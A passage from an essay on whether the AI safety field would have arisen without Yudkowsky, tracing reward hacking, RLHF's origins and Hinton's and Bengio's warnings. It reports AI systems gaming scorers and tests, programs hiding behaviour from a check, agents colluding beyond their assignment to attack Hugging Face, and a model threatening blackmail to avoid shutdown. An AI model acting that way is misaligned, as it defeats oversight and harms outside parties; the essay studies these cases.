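Tegmark and Russell might eventually have organised a conference without Tallinn, but they would have needed another donor and another reason for Musk to care. Without Yudkowsky, Bostrom's book would probably have appeared several years later, and a similar meeting might then have taken place towards the end of the decade.

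The ratings below describe how much each route, as it actually happened, depended on Yudkowsky. An independent route did not depend on him in any essential way. A partly dependent route would probably have existed without him, but in a weaker form or later. A dependent route relied on people or money that his work had brought to the subject.

| Route | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro's argument about drives | Partly dependent | He derived it from economics and recalls changing his mind in about 2004, but the Institute gave him an early audience and useful critics |
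| Legg's concern | Partly dependent | His theory came from Hutter and his forecast from Kurzweil, but he was debating Friendly AI two years before his thesis |
| Russell's 1995 question and his work with Ng | Independent | The question came before Yudkowsky's work, and the research had other purposes |
| Russell's later safety research and centre | Partly dependent | He had his own reasons for concern, but had read Yudkowsky and relied on a funder close to effective altruism |
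| The AAAI panel | Independent | Kurzweil and science fiction were enough to prompt it, though it produced no field devoted to the control of advanced AI |
| The 2015 conference and grants | Dependent | Tallinn came to the subject through Yudkowsky, and Musk had been impressed by a book that would probably have appeared later without him |

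## Would deep learning have brought engineers to the problem anyway?

AI researchers began to take the danger more seriously when their own systems started to work. Much of this progress came from deep learning, which trains large networks of artificial neurons on data instead of using handwritten rules. Perhaps engineers would then have found the problem without help from Yudkowsky or Bostrom, because anyone who trains a system to pursue an objective can see it do the wrong thing, as some engineers had since at least 1994.

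### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, taught a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. To guide it, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. So it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

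*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of seminar slides, explained the mistake with a smaller example. A bicycle loses 1 point for each of the three moves it has to make, then earns 100 for a fourth that reaches the goal. Riding straight there earns 97 points in total. A detour of one step back and one step forward loses 2 more points, so the direct route is best.

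Now suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for each of the three moves in the right direction. This bonus rewards detours, though it looks harmless because the direct route scores 106 points. A step back loses 1 point and the step forward again gains 2, so every detour adds 1 point. A bicycle that makes 1,000 detours before it finishes scores 1,106 points, and one that never finishes can add points without limit.

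Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general cause of such failures. Their solution gives each position s a value Φ(s), like a height on a hill. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is the difference in height (if later rewards count as much as earlier ones):

F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, a step back now loses the 3 points that a step forward gains, so a detour again loses 2 points. The bonuses on any round trip add up to zero. Ng and his co-authors proved that a bonus of this kind never changes which behaviour is best, while other kinds may.

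The theorem was much better than a one-off repair, but it solved a narrow problem. It protects the original reward from badly designed hints, but it doesn't help if that reward leaves out something the designer cares about. Ng and his colleagues, including Stuart Russell, described the failures as "bugs" in a training method. Russell's public warnings came fourteen years later.

### Creatures that fell over and programs that played dead

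Researchers in digital evolution, who breed computer programs by copying, mutating and selecting them, met the problem even more often. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from more than 50 researchers. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk by selecting for average speed over ten seconds, and got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. In another experiment, a program was supposed to repair faulty sorting software, and the test checked that the numbers came out in order. The repaired software passed by returning an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. A different test compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and every program then got a perfect score.

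Charles Ofria's experiment is closest to what safety researchers fear. He wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant separately and eliminated any that copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying when they appeared. When he varied the inputs, the programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed by luck. He finally had to track the copying rate along each line of descent. Without any understanding, the programs had evolved a crude version of Bostrom's "treacherous turn".

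Lehman and colleagues thought that the most common surprise in digital evolution was probably a gap between what researchers wanted and what they had selected for. Yet they knew of no earlier collection of stories about such surprises. Researchers fixed the fault, told the story at conferences and published only the experiment that worked. Lehman and colleagues wrote the stories down partly to convince biologists that digital evolution is as inventive as natural evolution. Their collection connects the stories with AI safety only towards the end, by citing what safety researchers had already written.

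### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Deep learning researchers made the best-known attempt to turn such failures into a research programme. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) covers accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from poor design. Amodei and his colleagues thought that talk of superintelligence could make the discussion needlessly speculative, so they illustrated their five problems with an office cleaning robot.

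| Problem | What the robot might do | Earlier research |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean | Little |
| Reward hacking | Cover a mess so that it can no longer see it | Little, and mostly theoretical |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a phone with the sweet wrappers, because nobody has time to check every decision | Some |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | A good deal |
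| Distributional shift | Clean an office with harsh chemicals that worked well in a factory | A good deal |

The last column is the most useful for judging what engineers would have done alone. They had already studied the last two problems because they met them in ordinary work. Some members of Amodei's team, for example, had trained speech recognition systems that were confidently wrong about noisy recordings. Engineers had given the first two problems much less attention. For side effects, Amodei and colleagues cited a 2012 LessWrong post in which Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's institute, informally asked for help with the mathematics of "reduced impact".

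The team had other links to these circles. Paul Christiano had written a paper on mathematical logic with Yudkowsky in 2013, and one of the Future of Life Institute's first grants supported his work on the five problems. Chris Olah had attended effective altruism's main conference in 2015, when AI risk was one of its leading topics. In the acknowledgements, the team thanked Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey, who all worked for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Toby Ord, who helped found effective altruism, and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. They also thanked Shane Legg and Peter Norvig, along with many engineers who had no obvious connection to either movement.

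These links prove contact, but not what each person would have worked on otherwise. The team could certainly have written about robustness and exploration without Yudkowsky. They would have been less likely to put side effects and reward hacking on the same list and call it all safety. Somebody might still have done so later, since the problems do turn up in practice. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with a real-world case each, though it also looked for aspects of those cases that the original scheme had missed.

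### Where RLHF came from

In late 2016 OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the program drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the race. The bicycle program had made the same mistake eighteen years earlier. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the boat program's mistake.

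Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas used this idea in 2008, before OpenAI existed. In their system, TAMER, a person watches a program play Tetris and signals approval or disapproval. TAMER learns to predict these signals and chooses the move with the highest predicted approval. Knox and Stone wanted to let people who could not program teach a machine. Stone, who later chaired Stanford's reassuring report on AI, was almost certainly not worried about superintelligence.

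The next step was to let people compare attempts instead of scoring them. Someone who can't say whether a robot's walk deserves a 6 or a 7 can usually say which of two walks is better. In 2011 Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published a method for training robots from such comparisons. Schoenauer had already seen a written objective fail badly. In a story that Lehman and colleagues collected, he used digital evolution to work out the underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions. The results scored very highly on a standard geological measure, but an expert said that nobody with the slightest experience could accept them.

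Christiano, Amodei, Legg and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind combined this approach with deep learning in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017). A person watches two short video clips, A and B, and picks the better one. One network learns to assign rewards that predict these choices, using the formula

P(person prefers A) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards it gives to the two clips. If the totals are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. If they are 2 and 1, it is 73%. Whenever the person picks the clip with the lower total, training moves the totals towards that choice. A second network meanwhile learns to behave in ways that earn the predicted reward. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

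Christiano and his co-authors acknowledged following the same basic approach as Akrour's group. Their contribution was to make it work with deep learning on harder tasks. But they also cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems* when explaining why it matters that a machine's objectives match people's values.

The idea of RLHF therefore did not depend on any fear of superintelligence, though that fear did influence who scaled the method up, and when. In 2019, when OpenAI was applying human feedback to summaries, an academic group led by Florian Böhm also trained a program to summarise news articles, using a reward learned from people's ratings of summaries. If Christiano's team had never existed, a comparable method for language models might have appeared two or three years later, though this is a guess.

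Human feedback also turned out to be a reward that a system can hack. In one of OpenAI's 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the person judging it to be grasping the object.

### From flattery to Hugging Face

By the mid-2020s such failures had reached the public. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, which weakened the part that had kept flattery in check.

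A far more serious case followed in July 2026, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data, during an OpenAI test of how well they could exploit weaknesses in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing answers. Many had been trying to cheat because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. Some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined in anyway.

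This is reward hacking, like the program that deleted the files of correct answers, but with planning and cooperation. It also resembles instrumental convergence, because the agents had many different tasks and knowing how to fool the scorer would have helped with nearly all of them.

METR acknowledged the limits of its evidence. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so they used often unreliable AI tools for much of the reading. Some of the agents' messages were missing from the data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The number of agents involved is more certain than their motive, which the investigators had to infer from what the agents wrote.

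Even so, nobody needs to have read Yudkowsky to be alarmed by such an event. If systems of this kind had existed without an AI safety field, the attack would still have been a crime against a real company, and its victims would have wanted an explanation. By 2026, incidents like this one could give engineers a much stronger reason for concern than a bicycle riding in circles.

### Would engineers have gone on patching?

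Engineers might have fixed each of these failures separately and never concluded that advanced AI is dangerous. The record before 2016 mostly supports this. Sims changed his simulation so that creatures got no reward for falling. Peter Krčah wanted to evolve creatures that jump. He first measured the height of their centre of gravity and got motionless towers. He then measured the height of the block that had started lowest, and got creatures on long poles that turned upside down as they fell. William Punch used digital evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the program put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists working with him corrected their model, but the program then broke another law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

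Amodei and colleagues argued that bad objectives have general causes and aren't just individual designers' mistakes. A robot can only observe part of what its designer cares about. A measure that usually goes along with success may stop doing so once a system tries hard to increase it. For example, a robot that earns points for using bleach may pour it down the drain. And any reward has to exist somewhere in the physical world, where a capable enough system could tamper with it. They admitted that designers could correct many of the failures seen in 2016 without much harm, but expected this to become harder as systems grew more complex and acted over longer periods.

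It is hard to find a laboratory that drew this wider lesson unaided. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had been debating Friendly AI since 2006, and Christiano and Amodei brought their own contacts to OpenAI. Companies that used machine learning commercially before 2016 are a better test. In 2013 Léon Bottou and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, published a study of systems that place advertisements. If such a system shows popular advertisements in larger type, they attract more clicks, which makes them look even more popular. The next year, a group of Google engineers described machine learning as a kind of debt, because systems that are quick to build become expensive to maintain. Both groups recognized a general pattern behind individual faults, but the danger they described was to revenue and maintenance budgets.

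That was a reasonable conclusion at the time, since an advertising system can't do much worse than lose money. Engineers in older industries have drawn wider lessons when accidents became bad enough. American mechanical engineers published a national code for steam boilers in 1915, after decades of fatal explosions. A similar code for AI agents might well follow a few events like the Hugging Face attack.

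The answer depends on whether AI systems fail openly and on a small scale before they can do anything irreversible. If they do, engineers can patch them as they patched boilers. Boiler engineers could learn from explosions because each one killed a limited number of people and left visible wreckage. But a system that makes a treacherous turn may give no such warning. Ofria found out what his programs were doing only because he happened to be measuring their copying rate outside the test too.

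The response to the Hugging Face attack shows how the two habits differ. An engineer could treat it as a security fault, close the channel through which the agents communicated, and resume testing. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigators to also ask, after such incidents, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. Aviation engineers would find these questions familiar. But METR grew out of a research centre that Christiano founded, and one of its three investigators came from Redwood Research, a laboratory with close ties to effective altruism. The people asking about root causes in 2026 were therefore not an independent sample of engineers.

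### What customers would have paid for

Engineers wouldn't have needed to draw the wider lesson to do the same research if customers would have paid for it. Customers clearly would have paid for RLHF. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger but lacked that training. Any company selling a language model would have wanted this result, whatever it thought about human extinction. Reward hacking in everyday products also costs the seller money, because customers want agents that fix faulty software instead of deleting the tests.

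Companies have less commercial reason to fix a failure that pleases their customers. Users' ratings had made GPT-4o more flattering, and this became a commercial problem only when enough people noticed and complained. A model that deceived its users more skilfully might have kept its good ratings.

Customers also have little reason to pay for preventing harm to strangers. Suppose a fault would cost a company's customers $2 million and other people $20 million, and would cost $5 million to prevent. Society would gain from preventing it, but the customers would not pay for it. The company would fix the fault only if a law, a lawsuit or the fear of a scandal made it responsible for the harm to other people. Hugging Face was in the same position as those other people in July 2026, since it was not running the test and had nothing to gain from the result.

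Companies would have been slowest to fund research on systems that did not exist yet. Scalable oversight is valuable now that agents produce more work than people can check, but hardly anyone was selling a product that needed it when "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed it as a research problem in 2016.

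## Would Hinton and Bengio have given their warnings anyway?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the engineers most likely to have drawn the wider lesson by themselves. Hinton, of the University of Toronto, co-wrote the 1986 paper that popularized back-propagation, a method by which neural networks learn from their errors. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, worked on attention, a technique central to modern language models. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Yann LeCun. In the spring of 2023, both began to warn that AI might wipe out humanity.

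Hinton and Bengio have each described at length how they changed their minds, so we can separate what alarmed them from the arguments they used afterwards, which may have come from other people.

### Hinton and the year 2070

Hinton had known about the danger for years. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes the two men talking at a Royal Society conference. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and placed himself "in the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. He also told the magazine that there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence". MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (January 2017) listed him among the scientists who made MIRI's concerns look respectable.

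When the New Statesman asked Hinton in 2023 why none of this had alarmed him at the time, he replied that people care much more about what will happen in their children's lifetimes than about what won't. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he said he had always thought superintelligence was far away and people could worry about it later, and he wished he had thought about it sooner. So in 2015 he already doubted that people could control something more intelligent than themselves, but he did not think the problem was urgent.

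Language models changed that. Hinton has said that one trigger was PaLM, a model from his employer, Google, that could explain why a joke was funny. In February 2023 he emailed Roger Grosse, a colleague at Toronto, to say that AI had a good chance of ending humanity in the next 20 years. He was more careful in public. When CBS News asked him in March whether AI could wipe out humanity, he answered, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say," according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. He then left Google, and on 1 May the New York Times published his warning.

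Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, quotes Hinton as saying that he had always planned to retire at 75 and only timed his departure so that he could talk freely to the newspaper, though people often say he resigned in order to speak. He would therefore have been free to speak in 2023 even if nobody had encouraged him. But he says his conversation with Grosse encouraged him to leave and speak out. Grosse was familiar with the safety field, having led an Anthropic study of how language models generalise that came out in August 2023.

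### Thousands of copies

Hinton's other reason came from his work on hardware. He had long assumed that making computer models more like the brain would make them better. By 2023 he thought digital computers had an advantage no brain could match, because many copies of one model can pool what they learn.

Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, imagined thousands of copies of a network sharing what they had learned from thousands of datasets by averaging their connection strengths. Suppose a connection starts with a strength of 0.50 in two copies. Training on medical papers raises it to 0.56 in one copy, and training on court judgments lowers it to 0.48 in the other. Both copies then continue from the average, 0.52. If they do this for every connection, and often enough to keep the copies similar, each copy learns from text it wasn't trained on.

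People can't do this, because no two brains have matching connections. A teacher has to produce sentences and hope that the pupil's brain changes in a useful way. Hinton calls computation that depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware "mortal", because the knowledge dies with the hardware.

Bengio puts human speech at about 39 bits per second. Hinton estimates that ChatGPT has about a trillion connections. If each takes 16 bits to store, reading them all aloud at that rate would take about 13,000 years, while a fast data-centre link carrying 100 billion bits per second could send them in less than three minutes.

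This is an argument about ability. An AI with the experience of a thousand doctors might just be an excellent doctor. To conclude that AI might take over, Hinton also needs instrumental convergence, and he was using it within days of the New York Times article. He warned a conference in early May, MIT Sloan reported, that AI systems able to set their own subgoals would seek more control. He later told Zhao that an AI would try to stay in existence and could talk the person in charge out of using a kill switch.

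Omohundro and Vinge had published these arguments long before, but Hinton named neither to Zhao. In the Nobel interview, he mentioned Turing as a forerunner. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he mentioned Yudkowsky only as somebody who is sure that superintelligence would kill everyone. Hinton considered that position extreme, along with LeCun's confidence that people will stay in control.

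Hinton could still have picked up parts of the argument without remembering where. He had talked to Bostrom, and his former student Ilya Sutskever helped found OpenAI. But Hinton already doubted that people could control a more intelligent machine, so the missing step was small, and Good had taken most of it in 1970. Hinton would very probably have given much the same warning without Yudkowsky.

### Bengio adds one and one

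Bengio had more contact with the safety field before 2023, but it had little effect on him. He says in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”* that he first encountered the idea of extinction from AI about ten years earlier. David Krueger, whose master's degree he supervised, was very concerned about it, but Bengio paid little attention. In a 2017 talk, he told his audience to set aside their fears because machines were still far from mastering what a two-year-old can do.

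In 2019 Bengio read Russell's *Human Compatible* before publication. He recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he understood the argument intellectually but still believed AI research was on a good course. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably be so different from current systems that nobody could design safeguards for it yet.

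Bengio describes his response to ChatGPT as gradual, though Time calls it "visceral". He first looked for the chatbot's failures and found some. Over the next month or two he grew more impressed, and when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 he saw clear progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. He had also spent more than two years working on a new training method that might supply it. Considering this method together with what ChatGPT could already do, he cut his estimate for the arrival of human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

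Bengio then combined this forecast with what he had learned from Russell. "One plus one equals two", he told Obsolete, meaning that nobody knew how to make such an AI safe and it might arrive in five years. Yudkowsky and his allies could not have supplied the forecast, which Bengio based partly on his own research. But the point about safety came from a book by Russell, who had spent years in contact with MIRI.

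He also said in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, that he had not taken the arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and young grandchild.

By his own account, Bengio first worried mainly about criminals and hostile governments, who could cheaply retrain a harmless language model for a harmful purpose. He also mentions losing control of autonomous systems, but he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable only after reading more about AI safety. Without that literature, he might have kept focusing on misuse for longer, as many of his colleagues did.

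### The argument on loan

Bengio made his case in a May 2023 essay, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. Its first hypothesis is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because brains are biological machines. Its second is that a computer with human-level learning would surpass people because it can copy itself and share experience. From these he infers that somebody could build a superintelligent AI that pursues its own goals, and that such an AI could be catastrophic if its goals did not firmly include human well-being.

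The simplest way this could happen is for a murderous person to do it on purpose. That would only require a recipe that enough people can get hold of, so the argument doesn't depend on a theory of machine motives. Bengio thinks this risk would justify investing heavily in prevention even if every other danger turned out to be imaginary. He could have reached this conclusion from what he knew about software and people.

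Bengio relies on older work when he discusses accidental disasters. One of his examples, an AI that turns most of the planet into computing equipment, closely resembles Yudkowsky's 2001 story about the Riemann Hypothesis. Bengio does not mention Yudkowsky. On safety, he cites Russell, Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute, Roman Yampolskiy (a former research adviser to MIRI) and Dan Hendrycks (the head of the Center for AI Safety). He thanks Hinton and Krueger, among others, for comments.

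Bengio also uses the field's failures as evidence. He writes that over two decades of work in AI safety suggest that alignment is hard. Two decades earlier, in 2003, almost the only people doing such work were Yudkowsky and a few of his acquaintances. If nobody had tried, Bengio could have said only that the problem was unsolved. That would be much weaker evidence that alignment is hard, since a problem may be unsolved only because nobody has worked on it.

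In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio answered the objections he had met in a year of debates. Some critics said that companies would build only well-behaved systems. He asked them to imagine an AI with a main goal and safety instructions in ordinary language. There is no problem if the AI can easily achieve the goal while respecting every reasonable reading of the instructions. If it can't, it will search for a reading that lets it reach the goal, as corporate lawyers do with tax codes. Legislators can close a loophole after a company has used it, but people may not get many chances to close loopholes used by an AI more intelligent than the best legal team.

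Other critics compared the worry to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward justifies acting on a tiny probability. He replied that the probability was not tiny, since the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. AI Impacts, a project that began at MIRI, ran that survey.

His analogies with fossil fuel companies and the drug thalidomide came from outside the safety field, so he would have had them anyway. The survey figure, the examples of reward hacking and the twenty years of failed attempts would have been missing or much less substantial.

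Seeing the chatbots was not enough to convince every expert. They alarmed Hinton and Bengio but not LeCun, who had shared their prize and had similar expertise. LeCun thought machines still lacked something big and called the fear of a takeover a "destructive moral panic". Bengio's view also depended partly on Hinton's. He credits a talk that Hinton gave at Cambridge in May 2023 with explaining why human-level AI would soon become superhuman. Their warnings are therefore better counted as one route than as two independent ones.

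### Who collected the signatures?

The public heard the warnings partly through two documents that neither man organised. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had run the Puerto Rico conference, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed it, but Hinton, who was still at Google, did not. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

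On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the leaders of other large laboratories. Fortune (2023) described the statement as a call for urgent regulation, but it does not mention regulation. Because it was short and vague about remedies, people who disagreed about what to do, including competitors, could all sign it.

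Both bodies depended on people and money that had come to the subject earlier. Jaan Tallinn, whom Yudkowsky's essays had persuaded, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety about $5 million in 2022. According to the Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), the hosts of Hinton's lecture at Cambridge included the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn had also helped to found.

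Hinton would have given his warning at almost the same time without any of them. As a Turing Award winner leaving Google to say that his life's work might be dangerous, he could have spoken to any newspaper, and his old Cambridge college would gladly have found him a lecture hall. Bengio might have taken a few months longer. His views were still shifting when he took his first public step, which was to sign a letter somebody else had written, and writing one himself would have been harder.

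The wording would have changed more. Bostrom had been writing about threats to humanity's survival since 2002, and effective altruists routinely listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio himself prefers "loss of control" to "existential risk", because people might lose control of an AI without dying out. Hinton usually talks about AI "taking over". Left to themselves, they would probably have written a longer statement, with more about elections, jobs and weapons, and fewer company leaders would have signed it.

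The warning's reception is harder to predict. LeCun complained that Hinton had been thinking about the subject for only a couple of months. In 2023 people could answer that others had been thinking about it for decades. Without an existing field, the complaint would have applied to nearly everybody who agreed with Hinton. On the other hand, critics could not have dismissed the warning as a product of internet forums or effective altruism. I doubt these effects cancel out, because newly worried journalists and officials needed somebody to explain the details, and the existing field had people ready to do it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8*, for example, soon summarised Bengio's essay for readers with no technical background.

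### After the warnings

In October 2023 Hinton and Bengio were first authors on a position paper about managing AI risks, with Russell and Krueger among their co-authors. The next month, around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit, Bengio took charge of an international scientific report loosely modelled on the United Nations' climate assessments. By mid-2024 it involved 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and more than 70 experts. The second full edition, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, warned that testing had become less reliable because models more often recognised when they were being tested.

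Such a report can only summarise existing research. Without Yudkowsky, Bengio's standing could still have brought the governments together, but in 2024 his experts would have had fewer papers on deception, reward hacking or loss of control to assess. They would still have had plenty to say about bias, privacy and fraud, which other researchers had studied for their own reasons.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. It could also screen the actions of other AI systems. If an agent proposed to delete a hospital's old records, for instance, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if that chance was above a fixed limit. This only helps if the estimates are accurate and not deceptive, and companies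 may still prefer agents that act without waiting for permission.

Bengio had suggested an AI without agency in 2023, and acknowledged that Armstrong and a co-author had discussed something similar in 2017. LawZero's initial funding of about $30 million also came partly from familiar sources. The donors included Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Bengio was famous enough that he could have found other backers, but he would have had to explain to most of them why an AI that does less was worth funding.

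By September 2026 Hinton and Bengio were writing with researchers from AI laboratories about Good's old idea of an intelligence explosion. Bengio had already given his own version in 2024, arguing that a single AI as good as the best human researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, all working without rest to build better AI. This follows naturally from Hinton's point about copies, and both men could have seen it without Yudkowsky once machines had begun to do research.

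### A field that starts in 2023

If every earlier route had failed, the field would have started with the warnings of 2023. Bengio forecast that year that human-level AI would arrive between 2028 and 2043. The new field would therefore have had 5 to 20 years to prepare, compared with 28 to 43 for one founded in 2000. Five years is about how long a student might take to finish a doctorate on alignment.

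Counting years exaggerates the loss, because the early field was tiny. A few well-funded university departments could probably have repeated its first decade of work in a year or two. But they could not have produced experienced researchers that quickly, or tests for misbehaviour that nobody had yet thought to look for. For example, Hinton's own evidence for self-preservation, which he described to Zhao, was an AI that threatened to reveal an engineer's affair after learning that the engineer might switch it off. This happened in an experiment at Anthropic, whose researchers had invented the engineer and the emails. They designed the experiment because they already suspected that a model might behave like this.

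A field led by Hinton and Bengio would also have had advantages that Yudkowsky's lacked. It would have started with two of the most cited scientists alive and with language models to experiment on. Its researchers would not have spent fifteen years trying to get professors to listen. But Hinton thought he was too old for further research and wanted to spend his time warning people, so Bengio would have done most of the work of building the field.

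Bengio took two years after his warning to start LawZero, even with donors ready to fund it. Without such donors, serious concern could plausibly still have begun in 2023, but an organised field with its own laboratories and funders might not have appeared until 2025 or 2026. Both dates assume that language models would have arrived when they did. Some of the companies that built them had connections to Yudkowsky's circle, and if the models had come later, Hinton and Bengio would probably have become alarmed later too.

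## Would the researchers and the money have come?

Hinton and Bengio already had salaries when they began warning people about AI, but most people who worked on AI safety in its first fifteen years needed someone to tell them about the problem and someone to pay them. Yudkowsky's writing brought in some of the researchers and donors, though they might have come later by another route.

### Essays that recruited

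Yudkowsky planned to use his writing to find staff. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki history, he told a mailing list in April 2003 that the Institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and mentioned plans for a book on rationality that would attract talented people. His essays and LessWrong later attracted such people. The Institute began inviting visiting fellows in 2009, and many of them had first encountered it through LessWrong. In February 2011 staff told GiveWell (2011) that the fellows received room and board, that some also got $1,500 a month, and that the programme cost only about $15,000 a month.

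The clearest numbers concern donors. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), the institute asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came into contact with it. Of about 35 people who answered, 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong and 4 named his Harry Potter novel, about 71% in total. LessWrong had also persuaded the anonymous donor in MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014) that Friendly AI was more pressing than their earlier concerns, and they then looked at the institute's papers mainly as a check.

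Some donors to Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, also became safety researchers. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, includes Victoria Krakovna ($33,104), who went on to work on safety at DeepMind; Daniel Ziegler ($5,000), who helped OpenAI apply human feedback to language models; and Buck Shlegeris ($72,684), who now runs Redwood Research. Nate Soares, who later led MIRI, gave $33,230. The list has only totals, so it doesn't show who gave before entering the field and who gave afterwards. MIRI's donors are also bound to have read more Yudkowsky than the average safety researcher.

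The field was also tiny. At a meeting of effective altruists in 2014, Yudkowsky reportedly said that only four people in the world worked full-time on Friendly AI: himself, Soares, their colleague Benja Fallenstein, and Stuart Armstrong at Bostrom's institute. When a sceptical listener asked Muehlhauser whether this definition was too strict, he suggested that Paul Christiano might count as half. MIRI employed three of these four and a half, though the count leaves out Bostrom and everyone who worked on strategy. Without Yudkowsky, the subject would have lost most of its technical researchers, but a rival founder could have matched their number by hiring three people.

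A reasonable guess is that more than half of the people who entered the field before *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 came through LessWrong, the essays or the novel. That share must have fallen afterwards, as students began to hear about AI safety from the news, university courses and people already working on it.

### Two researchers without him

One alignment researcher on LessWrong has tried to work out what he would be doing in "the closest world-without-Eliezer". He was sure he wouldn't have thought of the danger unprompted. The arguments about AI had seemed obviously correct to him once he looked at them, but he wouldn't have looked unless somebody had pointed them out. He would very likely still be working on agent foundations, but perhaps for the sake of biology or of making AI more capable, and he was unsure how much attention he would have paid to alignment.

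His account is more useful than simple gratitude because he separates his interest in the mathematics, which he thinks he would have had anyway, from his reason for applying it to safety. He needed very little persuading, so almost any competent messenger might have persuaded him. He could have read Bostrom's book in 2014, but by then he might have had a different career. If that career was in AI capabilities, he would have been speeding AI up instead of working on safety.

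Christiano is a harder case, and a more important one because he helped develop RLHF. His public work on AI safety seems to have begun on LessWrong. In December 2010, while a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he posted a scheme for running a dangerous AI under a form of encryption that lets a computer work on data without being able to read it. He used Yudkowsky's term "unfriendly AI" and addressed the same danger as Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments.

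Without Yudkowsky, Christiano would probably have started on AI safety about four years later, and done his best-known work a few years later than he did. By 2014 he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, where Russell taught, and *Superintelligence* came out that year. He could have met the problem through either. He had the ability and the inclination to take such arguments seriously, and his later research owed little to MIRI's agent foundations. A text he wrote before any contact with Yudkowsky's readers would be much better evidence that he could have come to the problem alone.

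### What a survey of researchers misses

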